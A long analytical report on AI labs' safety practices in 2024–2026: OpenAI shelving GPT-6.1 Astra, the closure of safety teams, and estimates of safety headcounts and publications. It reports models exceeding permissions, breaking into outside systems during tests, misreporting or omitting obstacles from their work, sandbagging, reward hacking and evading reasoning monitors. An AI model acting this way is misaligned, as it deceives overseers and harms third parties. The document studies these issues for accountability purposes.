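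Labs can also keep testing after a release. OpenAI runs its models on its own servers, so it can add a safeguard or withdraw a model within hours. It said it would continue its automated jailbreak search on GPT-5.6 for as long as customers were using the model. Testing and fixing models after release is a reasonable way to handle ordinary misuse, because the first few cases do limited damage and help OpenAI fix the problem. It works badly for biological weapons, because even one successful misuse may do unacceptable harm.

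OpenAI could delay a release to allow more time for safety testing, but competition makes delays expensive. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported that they faced pressure to keep offering better models to justify their valuations. OpenAI still held a model back later that month.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

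OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October 2026, but announced on September 28 that it would not. The Wall Street Journal first reported the story, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* gives the test results that the Journal reported. The model sometimes went ahead with a project without asking the user's permission, and it used outside tools when doing so was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and hadn't done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

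Despite these faults, GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to give up when a task became difficult, which customers want in a model that works for hours on its own. But a model that keeps trying can also try things it has no permission to do, such as looking for a password it needs to repair a program. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised limits and for telling users what it had done.

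It isn't clear who made the decision. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, and Jain explained the decision to the press. The safety staff's findings evidently influenced the decision, but that doesn't show that Jain could have stopped the release if Altman had wanted to go ahead.

The delay probably hurt OpenAI's business less than delaying a flagship model usually would. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before the announcement. Customers so had new models to buy, much as they would have had an older GPT-4o under the fallback plan. The announcement came at an awkward time, one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference,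 but the launch was still at least a few days away.

A release would also have been unusually risky for OpenAI. During a test in July, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models only the week before the announcement, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington the day after it. If GPT-6.1 Astra had then exceeded its instructions on a customer's computer, OpenAI would have had to explain why it sold a model that had done the same in its own tests. Stopping the release therefore carried little risk compared with going ahead. The decision shows that internal tests can stop a flagship release at OpenAI under those conditions, but not that they would stop one the company badly needed at a less sensitive time.

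### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, seven weeks after the announcement and 17 to 47 days after the planned October launch, depending on the intended day. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. This suggests that shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did OpenAI little commercial harm.

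GPT-6.2 Astra had some of the same problems as GPT-6.1 Astra, including inaccurate reporting, which was one of the reasons Jain had given for holding back the earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by thezvi, says that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work." In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading OpenAI's monitoring of its written reasoning.

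OpenAI may have lowered its standard, or GPT-6.2 Astra may have been well above it. Failing to mention an obstacle is less serious than giving a false account of one's actions, and OpenAI doesn't list a tendency to exceed permissions among the ways the new model is worse. A table comparing the scores of GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would help considerably to answer the question.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* raised a different objection. Two weeks before the launch, OpenAI had limited its most capable cybersecurity model to vetted teams because of the risk, but it was now selling models with comparable abilities to anyone. OpenAI still reserves the version that refuses fewer hacking requests for a small approved group, which weakens the objection somewhat, but two weeks is a short time to establish that the safeguards on the public version work.

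In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the launch, OpenAI named GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back because it needed more time, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). OpenAI also said it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour while a model is still in training. If OpenAI keeps to this, evaluators should find more of the serious problems months before a launch, when stopping is easier.

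### Staff who doubt that more testing is enough

On November 24, a week after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. It had spoken to more than two dozen people who knew about the internal discussions. Some thought researchers could still solve the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The companies were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

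The sources' main worry was that tests were becoming less reliable. Labs train their models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a more capable model finds more ways to get the reward by cheating. Evaluators have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes as it works, but some of the newest models reveal less of it or write misleading explanations to satisfy them, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

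If that is right, extra days of testing help less than they used to. A model that recognises a test and behaves well for a week can do so for a month, and the longer test will only make evaluators more confident in a wrong answer. In a similar finding, OpenAI deliberately pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, and the model could do badly on purpose in tests without the monitors noticing. Evaluators would need better methods, which come from research that takes months or years, too long to fit between the end of training and a launch. Superalignment's 2023 plan included such research.

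A model can still be dangerous when it is kept inside the company. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment check before staff could use it. The pressure to finish this check quickly comes from colleagues waiting to use the model in their research, rather than from a launch date.

Axios's sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Some said they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, but IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* points out that Axios's report includes no response from executives to that charge. Still, the concern extends beyond a few dissidents. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a letter asking the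 US government to support international work on tools for regulating the pace of AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to strengthen security. Neither company announced a halt to model releases. The day before the Axios report, OpenAI began adding to ChatGPT a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation.

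## Safety teams disbanded or merged at Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Executives at Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have closed whole safety teams, usually by moving most of the staff elsewhere in the company. Those people may keep their jobs and even do similar work, but the team loses its headcount, manager and place in the budget, and can no longer ask for more chips or time.

### Microsoft's ethics and society team

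Microsoft's central Office of Responsible AI writes the company's rules for AI. A former employee said product designers would read the office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The ethics and society team worked out how the principles applied to particular products, and wrote rules where none existed. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* is the fullest account of the team's closure. It draws on a recording of an internal meeting, so it is better sourced than most reports about team closures.

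The team peaked in 2020 at about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022, Microsoft cut it to about seven and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president of AI, told the team that the chief executive and the chief technology officer were putting "very very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined. He said the team was "evolving" rather than going away, with more of its work to be done inside the product teams.

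On March 6, 2023, about five months later, the remaining members learned on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all. They lost their jobs in a round of layoffs that affected 10,000 employees. Meyer (2023) wrote in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* that Microsoft's product teams now had plenty of people responsible for putting the principles into practice. The company made the same point in its defence, saying it had increased the number of such people "over the past six years". This may well be true, but the number could still have fallen in the last year.

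Most of the damage to the team had probably happened by October. The seven people who stayed told Platformer that they were too few to carry out their plans, so the team Microsoft closed in March could already do little of its job. A team that has shrunk by three-quarters is much easier to close, though nothing suggests that Montgomery planned the closure in two steps.

### Meta's responsible AI and risk-review staff

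Meta had closed a similar group in September 2022. Its Responsible Innovation team, founded in 2018, had about two dozen members, and the company said most would get other roles but did not guarantee everyone a job, according to Fortune (2022). Meta also said it remained committed to the team's aims.

In November 2023, Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team, which worked on the safety of its AI products during development and after release. A spokesperson said most members would join its generative AI product division and others would work on AI infrastructure, according to Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023). Without a headcount from before the move, outsiders can't check how many of the team's posts were kept.

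Michael Bennett, who leads work on responsible AI at Northeastern University, told TechTarget that Meta may have wanted the team to contribute more to revenue, or may have wanted its members to continue their work closer to the engineers. Their assignments a year later would show which motive was correct, since many of them would be building products if Meta's aim was revenue.

Their new teams were reorganised in May 2025, when Meta split its AI organisation into smaller groups to speed up product development, as Axios reported in *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). Meta cut no jobs, but a safety specialist who had moved in 2023 could have had a second new manager within 18 months, one even less likely to know why the post existed.

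Later in 2025, Meta cut staff in its risk organisation, which checks new product features against regulations and ethical standards. Little of the organisation's work is AI safety in the sense of the other cases, but the cuts show that reviewers can lose their jobs when a company thinks software can replace them. Fortune (2025) reports that NPR had seen internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of Meta's privacy and social risk assessments. In October, Michel Protti, the chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told employees that technology could now handle routine processes and that the company needed fewer people in some roles.

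Protti didn't say how many jobs Meta would cut (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*), but unnamed sources put the number at more than 100, according to SightsIn Plus. Meta also cut 600 jobs in its AI division that week, so the layoffs weren't limited to risk staff. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* reports that Meta folded one of the affected teams into a renamed compliance group.

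Automation is a better reason for cutting reviewers than pressure to ship, if the software sorts the cases correctly. Meta planned to automate the review of low-risk updates. Suppose a company makes 1,000 updates a year and its software classes 900 as low-risk. If the software is wrong about 2% of those, 18 risky updates reach customers without human review. A few reviewers checking a random sample of the 900 could discover this, but their jobs look the least necessary when the software seems to work.

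### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment at OpenAI

After closing Superalignment in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded two more teams that worked on its long-term mission. One of them, AGI Readiness, studied whether OpenAI and the rest of the world could manage AGI safely, and its head, Miles Brundage, advised the company's executives and board. In October 2024, he announced in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he was leaving and that the team would be split up. He wrote that its economists would move under OpenAI's new chief economist and that the other members would join various teams.

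Rosie Campbell testified in *Musk v. Altman* that about half of her team left OpenAI rather than take another job there, according to a Business Insider report in Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. Her testimony doesn't establish how many people that was. Piedmont Exedra reported that OpenAI had given the members a chance to find other posts, but that Campbell saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do.

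Brundage explained his own departure at length, but not why OpenAI closed the team instead of appointing another head. He said some of the team's projects would move to Mission Alignment, a team under Joshua Achiam that Altman had announced a month earlier.

OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team too, in early 2026. The team had seven employees, all of whom moved to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. (Data Phoenix gives its size as six or seven.) Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist", studying how AI will change the world. OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation and said the others were doing similar work, but didn't disclose their new posts, according to Ropek's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026). Any AGI Readiness project still running by then had lost its team for the second time in about 16 months.

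Whether Mission Alignment was a safety team is debatable. Ropek quotes an OpenAI description of its purpose as making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values." dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world* reports that, after the closure, an OpenAI spokesperson described it as a support unit that explained the company's mission to employees and the public. If the spokesperson was right, OpenAI lost little safety research in 2026, but the 2024 closure of AGI Readiness looks worse, because part of that team's work went to a communications team.

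### What OpenAI has built since

OpenAI added some oversight after disbanding its Superalignment team. In May 2024, it set up a committee to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board, according to Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Neither step replaced the researchers who had left. In early 2026, OpenAI hired a head of preparedness, whose job Altman described as preparing for severe risks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

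The larger change came in July 2026, when OpenAI put its safety teams under its research organisation. They now report to Mia Glaese, the former head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left at the same time, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. In a memo to staff explaining the change, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before" (quoted in PYMNTS, *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, 2026). *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) described the merger as the latest in a long line of safety departures and closures.

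A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) describes this as part of the restructuring. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists, according to an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Both sides could be describing the same events. If OpenAI had moved most of the team's members to other managers and left a small group under the old name, a departing member would call that a disbandment and a spokesperson would not. A list of the team's positions in June and August, and the manager for each, would show whether this happened. For now, I would treat the closure as unconfirmed.

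### Should safety staff have their own team?

Chen argues for merging so that safety staff have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. This is a serious argument, because an evaluator who works beside the people training a model can get a fault fixed while that is still easy. Goldman also points out that people working on the safety of future AGI produced some of the best methods for controlling today's chatbots. Those methods help only once a product team adopts them.

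The case against merging is about money and promotion. A separate safety team has a budget that outsiders can at least ask about, and a manager who has failed if the safety work doesn't get done. In a merged team, one person usually chooses between a safety experiment and a new feature, and will probably get more credit for the feature. Holmström and Milgrom's argument for making hard-to-measure work a separate job applies to safety work.

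Safety posts merged into product teams are also easy to lose without anyone noticing. Suppose a company spreads a safety team of 28 across seven product teams, four to each. A year later, it tells each product team to cut four posts, and the managers choose the people who contribute least to the next launch. All 28 safety posts could disappear even though no executive decided to cut safety. If the 28 had still been one team, someone would have had to decide to close it, and would probably have had to explain the decision to the press.

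Chen's argument depends on where safety staff work and when they see a model, while the objection depends on who pays and promotes them. Many companies place lawyers or accountants in a business unit but have them report to a central department. An AI lab could do the same with safety staff, though the central department would still need someone senior enough to protect its budget.

Little is known about what merged staff went on to do, especially at Microsoft and Meta. At OpenAI, some of the researchers who stayed after Superalignment closed got permission to continue similar projects in other teams, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there who still had friends at the company. This counts in favour of merging, because the research continued. AGI Readiness counts against it, because half the team left before the merger could bring them closer to the engineers.

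The July 2026 merger at OpenAI offers more direct evidence. Less than three months later, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results. Jain, who explained the decision to the press, by then worked under the head of research. Safety staff inside a research organisation can evidently help stop a flagship release, but this release was unusually easy to stop, so a separate team might have stopped it just as well.

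Separate safety teams have also had failures. Superalignment had its own leaders and a public promise of compute, but still couldn't get its requests approved. In 2022, Microsoft's ethics and society team studied Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from written descriptions, and found that a prompt containing an artist's name could produce images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team proposed blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace for their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a few countries. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

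So a separate team doesn't guarantee influence. I still find the objection to merging stronger for budgets, because a separate team that can't get enough chips can at least complain, as Superalignment's leader did. After a merger, even the safety staff may not know how many chips they were supposed to get.

### What resignations reveal about budgets

The best-known figure for departures from OpenAI comes from Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024. That August, he told Goldman that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained, a loss of about 47%. Goldman doesn't explain how Kokotajlo counted. Kokotajlo had been gone for four months, so he presumably relied on his own knowledge of his former colleagues and on what friends told him.

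Goldman names ten people who had left, including Leike and cofounders Sutskever and John Schulman. Kokotajlo himself brings the total to 11 of the 14 departures he counted, if his count included all of them. Ordinary turnover would not explain so many departures, since at an assumed rate of 20% a year, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months.

The estimate also tracks only one group of people, so it leaves out any researchers OpenAI hired in 2024. It excludes staff working on the safety of current models, and Goldman notes that OpenAI still had such people. Kokotajlo's figure therefore doesn't show that OpenAI halved its spending on safety.

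The departures had more than one cause. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" as the company turned toward products, but said he couldn't speak for all of them. Schulman left for Anthropic, according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*. In September 2024, Mira Murati and Bob McGrew announced they were leaving too. Kahn's sources had linked both to the refusals of Superalignment's compute requests, so their exits could in principle have made chips easier to get.

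A resignation is weak evidence about a safety team's budget because safety researchers have many other reasons to leave. If a prominent researcher had a 30% chance of resigning in a year when the lab cut the team's resources and a 20% chance in a year when it didn't, a resignation would raise a 50% estimate of a cut to only 60%. A stated reason can be much stronger evidence. If the chance of a researcher resigning and publicly blaming a lack of compute were 10% in a year with a cut and 1% in a year without one, such a resignation would raise the same 50% estimate to 91%.

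Few of the people who left have cited a lack of resources. Leike did, writing that his team had been struggling for compute. Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence in OpenAI and that people focused on AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized" (Fortune, 2024), which may or may not include their budgets. Brundage wanted fewer limits on what he could publish and more independence from the industry. He also said he lacked time for research he thought important, but in the same post he praised OpenAI for increasing its investment in safety.

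Two resignations in February 2026 fit the same pattern. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that it was hard to make sure the organisation's values really guided its actions, according to Scripps News. In that account, neither blamed a shortage of staff or chips.

Campbell's case resembles Leike's, although she is unlikely to have left for lack of compute, since she testified that OpenAI didn't necessarily need large amounts of it for its mission. She had looked for a post in which she could continue her work and found none. For a researcher who needs little compute, losing the post has much the same effect as losing compute had on Superalignment.

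## Counting safety staff from outside the labs

Resignations don't show how many people remain on a safety team. When the major AI labs declined to give figures, a Bloomberg columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them from public information. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the rough result suggests "a disturbing imbalance" between safety work and the effort to make models more powerful.

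### The Glass.ai estimate

According to a column in Mint, Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It estimated that the four labs had more than 11,000 employees, so safety staff made up about 3.4% of the total.

The column gives a separate figure only for Anthropic, which had 119 of the 373. The other three labs had 254 between them and can't be ranked. Anthropic had around 3,000 employees in May 2026, according to *Anthropic*, Palazzolo's organisation chart in The Information. Safety staff would then be about 4% of its workforce, compared with roughly 3.2% at the other three labs combined. The difference would disappear if Glass.ai had wrongly classified about 25 people at Anthropic as safety staff.

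To find safety staff, Glass.ai collected text from LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It looked for people who worked on keeping AI tools in line with human values, making them secure, or preventing them from driving users into psychosis. It counted broadly, including some people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety "fellows" on temporary contracts, and people who took part in bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws.

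The count of full-time staff includes bug bounty participants, who may have worked for only a weekend and may not be employees at all. Anyone who isn't an employee would add to the 373 but not to the 11,000. On the other hand, Glass.ai will have missed employees who have no public profile or whose profile doesn't mention safety.

The second error is probably larger, but it would have to be very large to change the conclusion. If a tenth of the 373 were not safety staff, 336 would remain. If Glass.ai found only 60% of the real safety staff, the true number would then be 560, or about 5% of employees. If it found only a third, the number would be about 1,000, or 9%.

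OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told the columnist that the estimates were too low, and again declined to provide their own. xAI didn't reply. OpenAI said it had large and growing teams working on safety, and Google DeepMind said it had "an extensive team contributing to it across the company". Anthropic said that it embedded safety across all its key teams and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of people "whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI."

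Anthropic's answer shows why an outsider would miss people, but it doesn't explain well why Anthropic didn't supply the number itself. The company knows what its employees work on, whichever team they are on. Its own phrase about people's day jobs would work as a definition, and a manager could apply it to a team list in an afternoon.

Labs have a better reason not to publish their safety headcount. If one lab published a strict count of 150 and a rival later published a generous count of 600, the first would look careless about safety even if it had more people doing the same work. A lab therefore gains nothing by publishing first unless the others have to use the same definition.

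### What counts as safety work

It is hard to say whether security engineers count as safety staff. An engineer who stops thieves from copying a model's files does safety work by most definitions, because a thief could strip out the safeguards and use the model to plan attacks. But any company with a valuable secret employs such engineers, and the same engineer may spend half the week on staff laptops and passwords.

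Content moderators review reported conversations and accounts for fraud, harassment or illegal images. Someone worried about chatbots harming vulnerable users would count them as safety staff, but someone worried about losing control of a superintelligent system probably wouldn't. Companies also often hire contractors for this work, and they may not appear in a lab's headcount.

The hardest researchers to classify are those whose methods make a model both safer and more useful. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it exceeded its permissions and gave inaccurate accounts of its work. A researcher who trains these behaviors out of a model reduces a danger and removes an obstacle to selling it. Any split of that researcher's time between safety and product work would be a guess, because the same experiment serves both purposes.

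These choices can matter more than any counting error. The table shows an invented lab with 3,000 employees, and each row adds one group to those above it.

| Group added to the count | People added | Running total | Share of all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers on alignment and evaluators of dangerous abilities | 60 | 60 | 2% |
| Staff who build safeguards and watch for misuse | 60 | 120 | 4% |
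| Security engineers | 90 | 210 | 7% |
| Content moderators | 90 | 300 | 10% |
| Researchers who train models to follow instructions | 300 | 600 | 20% |

The lab could truthfully report 2% or 20%, or 15% if it counted half the time of the last group. It could also raise its share under a fixed definition by giving existing staff new titles, much as it could relabel compute.

The best definition depends on what the figure is for. To measure how much a lab spends on safety beyond what its business requires, one could exclude any job the lab would still pay for if it cared only about keeping customers. That would remove most of the last group and many of the security engineers. A count of the people making the models less dangerous would include those groups, whatever the lab's motive for hiring them. A critic who finds the share tiny and a lab that finds the estimate far too low may both be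 right, since the critic usually has the first purpose in mind and the lab the second.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives a much narrower count, covering technical safety research. It estimates 30 full-time equivalents at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. (Two people who each spend half their time on the work make one full-time equivalent.) Its total for the whole field, including universities and nonprofits, is 604. The OpenAI figure is close to the roughly 16 people Daniel Kokotajlo thought were still working on AGI safety there in August 2024.

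The two labs therefore have 45 people in total by this count, while Glass.ai found 254 across the same two labs and xAI. Some of the difference comes from including xAI and from hiring between the two estimates, but most of it probably comes from the definition of safety staff. The narrow count covers teams that do technical safety research full time, and some of its numbers are estimates based on the labs' research agendas and publications. It can easily miss people who work on safety for part of the week.

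A lab's team structure also affects the count. If some of OpenAI's safety staff have called themselves just "researchers" since the July 2026 merger, a repeat of Glass.ai's search would find fewer of them, even if their work hadn't changed.

Even a correct headcount would be only a rough guide to what the staff achieve. The column in Mint points out that a core team of about a dozen people, at a company of about 4,000, did most of the protein research that won DeepMind's Demis Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. One person was the main author of Anthropic's 84-page constitution, the moral guidelines for its Claude models. The columnist treats such cases as signs of how little labs spend on work they advertise. But they also show that a few people can do a great deal when a lab backs them, and a headcount doesn't show whether they have that backing.

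### The share of publications about safety

Counting publications avoids the problem of vague job titles. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) estimated the share of publications about safety at three labs. The sample was 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023.

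Finke gave the title of each publication to a language model, Gemini-Flash-3, which estimated the probability that the topic was safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to one or zero, so a publication counted either fully or not at all.

Rounding matters most for the research that is hardest to classify. If the model gives each of ten papers on training methods a 40% chance of being about safety, the expected number of safety papers is four, but rounding each probability to the nearest whole number produces a count of zero.

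Finke used these ones and zeros to estimate how the safety share changed over time at each company. The method models the chance that a new publication is about safety as a line of straight segments that can change direction at certain dates. Publications from neighbouring months help to estimate this chance, on the assumption that it changes gradually.

OpenAI's share rose over time and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. Anthropic's fell, in what Finke called a "very robust downwards trend". Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that people who judged it and OpenAI only on current output might rank them equally.

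The ranking is less certain than the trends. In a later version of the study posted on a discussion forum, Finke warned that the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do. These intervals show the range of shares that fit the data reasonably well, and Finke used a fairly lenient 90% level. The samples are small. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, and if three of a year's six posts are about safety, the 90% interval for that year alone runs from about 15% to 85%. Using data from neighbouring years narrows the interval, but not enough to rank the labs reliably.

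Anthropic's decline may also be partly due to where it publishes. A reader pointed out that many of its safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program hadn't searched, and Finke agreed that a second version should include them. If a lab publishes 20 posts a year, 12 of them about safety, and then moves six of those 12 to another site, the safety share on its main site falls from 60% to 43% (6 of 14) even though it is publishing the same research. Finke also suggested that the staff behind products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had begun to publish more, which would lower the safety share without any drop in safety publishing.

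Google DeepMind's figures aren't comparable with the other two. A paper index has a lower bar for inclusion than a company's front page, so it includes more routine work. DeepMind also does a lot of scientific research unrelated to chatbots, which it can publish without helping its rivals. Papers on proteins, for example, lower the safety share but have no bearing on how DeepMind divides its staff between making Gemini safer and making it more capable.

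Finke still thought DeepMind's share was closer than the others to the true share of researchers' time. A commenter on the forum disagreed, arguing that the relevant number is the safety share of work on the leading language models, and that labs publish little of that work. Finke had expected labs to publish successful results after perhaps six months, but the commenter replied that labs rarely share research that improves their best models.

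If the commenter is right, the published share makes labs look more committed to safety than they are. A lab with 90 capability projects and ten safety projects might publish ten of the capability projects and eight of the safety projects. Safety would then make up 44% of its publications but 10% of its projects. The lab would also seem to be improving if it became more secretive about its capability work.

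The study could instead undercount safety work at Google DeepMind, because any safety work that DeepMind declines to publish would lower its share in the study. Safety researchers there whom Finke knows personally reported more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish, but this is second-hand and Finke doesn't say how many researchers reported it.

Finke proposed using preprints (papers posted online before formal review) and weighting each one by its number of authors, so that a short note by one person would not count as much as a year's work by twenty. Even this improved count would miss capability research that labs don't publish, so it would still be a poor measure of how a lab divides its staff.

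### Figures since March 2026

Finke recommended the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index as a much better version of the study. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, grades companies on their safety practices. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. The grades are useful for comparing how labs behave, but they can't be converted into headcounts, and Axios' summary includes no staff counts.

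Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus helps with the other half of the calculation, the total number of employees. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that, according to an amended version, headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 30, 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* adds that revenue per employee was $6.6 million over the last 12 months. Neither article gives a number for safety staff.

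The revenue figures allow a rough estimate of Anthropic's total headcount. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up 1,206% on a year earlier, which implies about $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Its revenue for all of 2025 was $4.59 billion, so it took in about $2.1 billion in the last quarter. Revenue over the 12 months was therefore about $35 billion, and dividing that by $6.6 million per employee gives about 5,300 employees. If Anthropic used its average headcount over the year to calculate revenue per employee, its headcount in September was higher.

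Anthropic presumably hired safety staff between March and September, so dividing March's 119 people by September's 5,300 employees, which gives 2.2%, would probably understate their share. To keep the share at 4%, Anthropic would have needed about 210 safety staff by September.

Job advertisements give some indication of where the labs have grown. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles over a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. If safety had kept a constant share of Anthropic's other openings, its share of all openings would have fallen by about a sixth, for example from 4% to 3.3%. A lab can hire more safety researchers every month while they become a smaller part of the company. Openings are an imperfect guide to hiring, because an advertisement may cover ten posts or never lead to a hire.

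Headcount is also becoming a weaker measure of how much work a team can do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's own study, reports that by August 2026 its AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Rai reports that Anthropic increasingly uses Claude to automate evaluations and safety audits. A small safety team with many agents could therefore run more tests than a large one without them.

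But agents need compute, and a safety team may get less of it per person than other teams. Suppose safety staff are 4% of a company's employees, and agents across the company work six hours for every employee hour. If the safety staff get only two agent hours for each hour they work, they and their agents account for about 1.7% of all hours worked by people and agents.

The number of people still matters, because someone has to check what the agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents wrote. Unread output is a particular problem for an evaluation team, which may be running a test to find the one strange result in a thousand.

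Repeating the Glass.ai count now could undercount safety staff at Anthropic. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that in late 2026 the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, nearly as many people as Glass.ai found there in March. An engineer on a temporary assignment may never mention it on LinkedIn.

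## Anthropic and OpenAI move staff and computing power to safety in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI labs began to disclose that their models had broken into outside computer systems without authorisation during tests. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On July 30, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Meta and Google had disclosed similar break-ins by the end of September.

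Over the following months, Anthropic and OpenAI moved staff and compute to safety and held back some of their training. Anthropic has said more about the people it moved and OpenAI more about the compute, so it is hard to tell which lab did more.

### The transfers at Anthropic

In August, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, the company saw no need at that point to pause training, which OpenAI had done. But on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay and further transfers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

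By then, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports that most of them came from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for completing tasks, and inference engineers make the finished model run quickly and cheaply. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 other employees, including some of its senior technical leaders.

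If "dozens" means at least 24, the moves since August total more than 270 people. That is about 5% of the roughly 5,300 employees that Anthropic's prospectus implies, and over twice the 119 safety staff Glass.ai found there in March. But the August group probably shouldn't count in full, because most definitions of safety work exclude keeping a product running reliably. Without that group, the transfers total at least 124 people, still enough to roughly double Glass.ai's figure.

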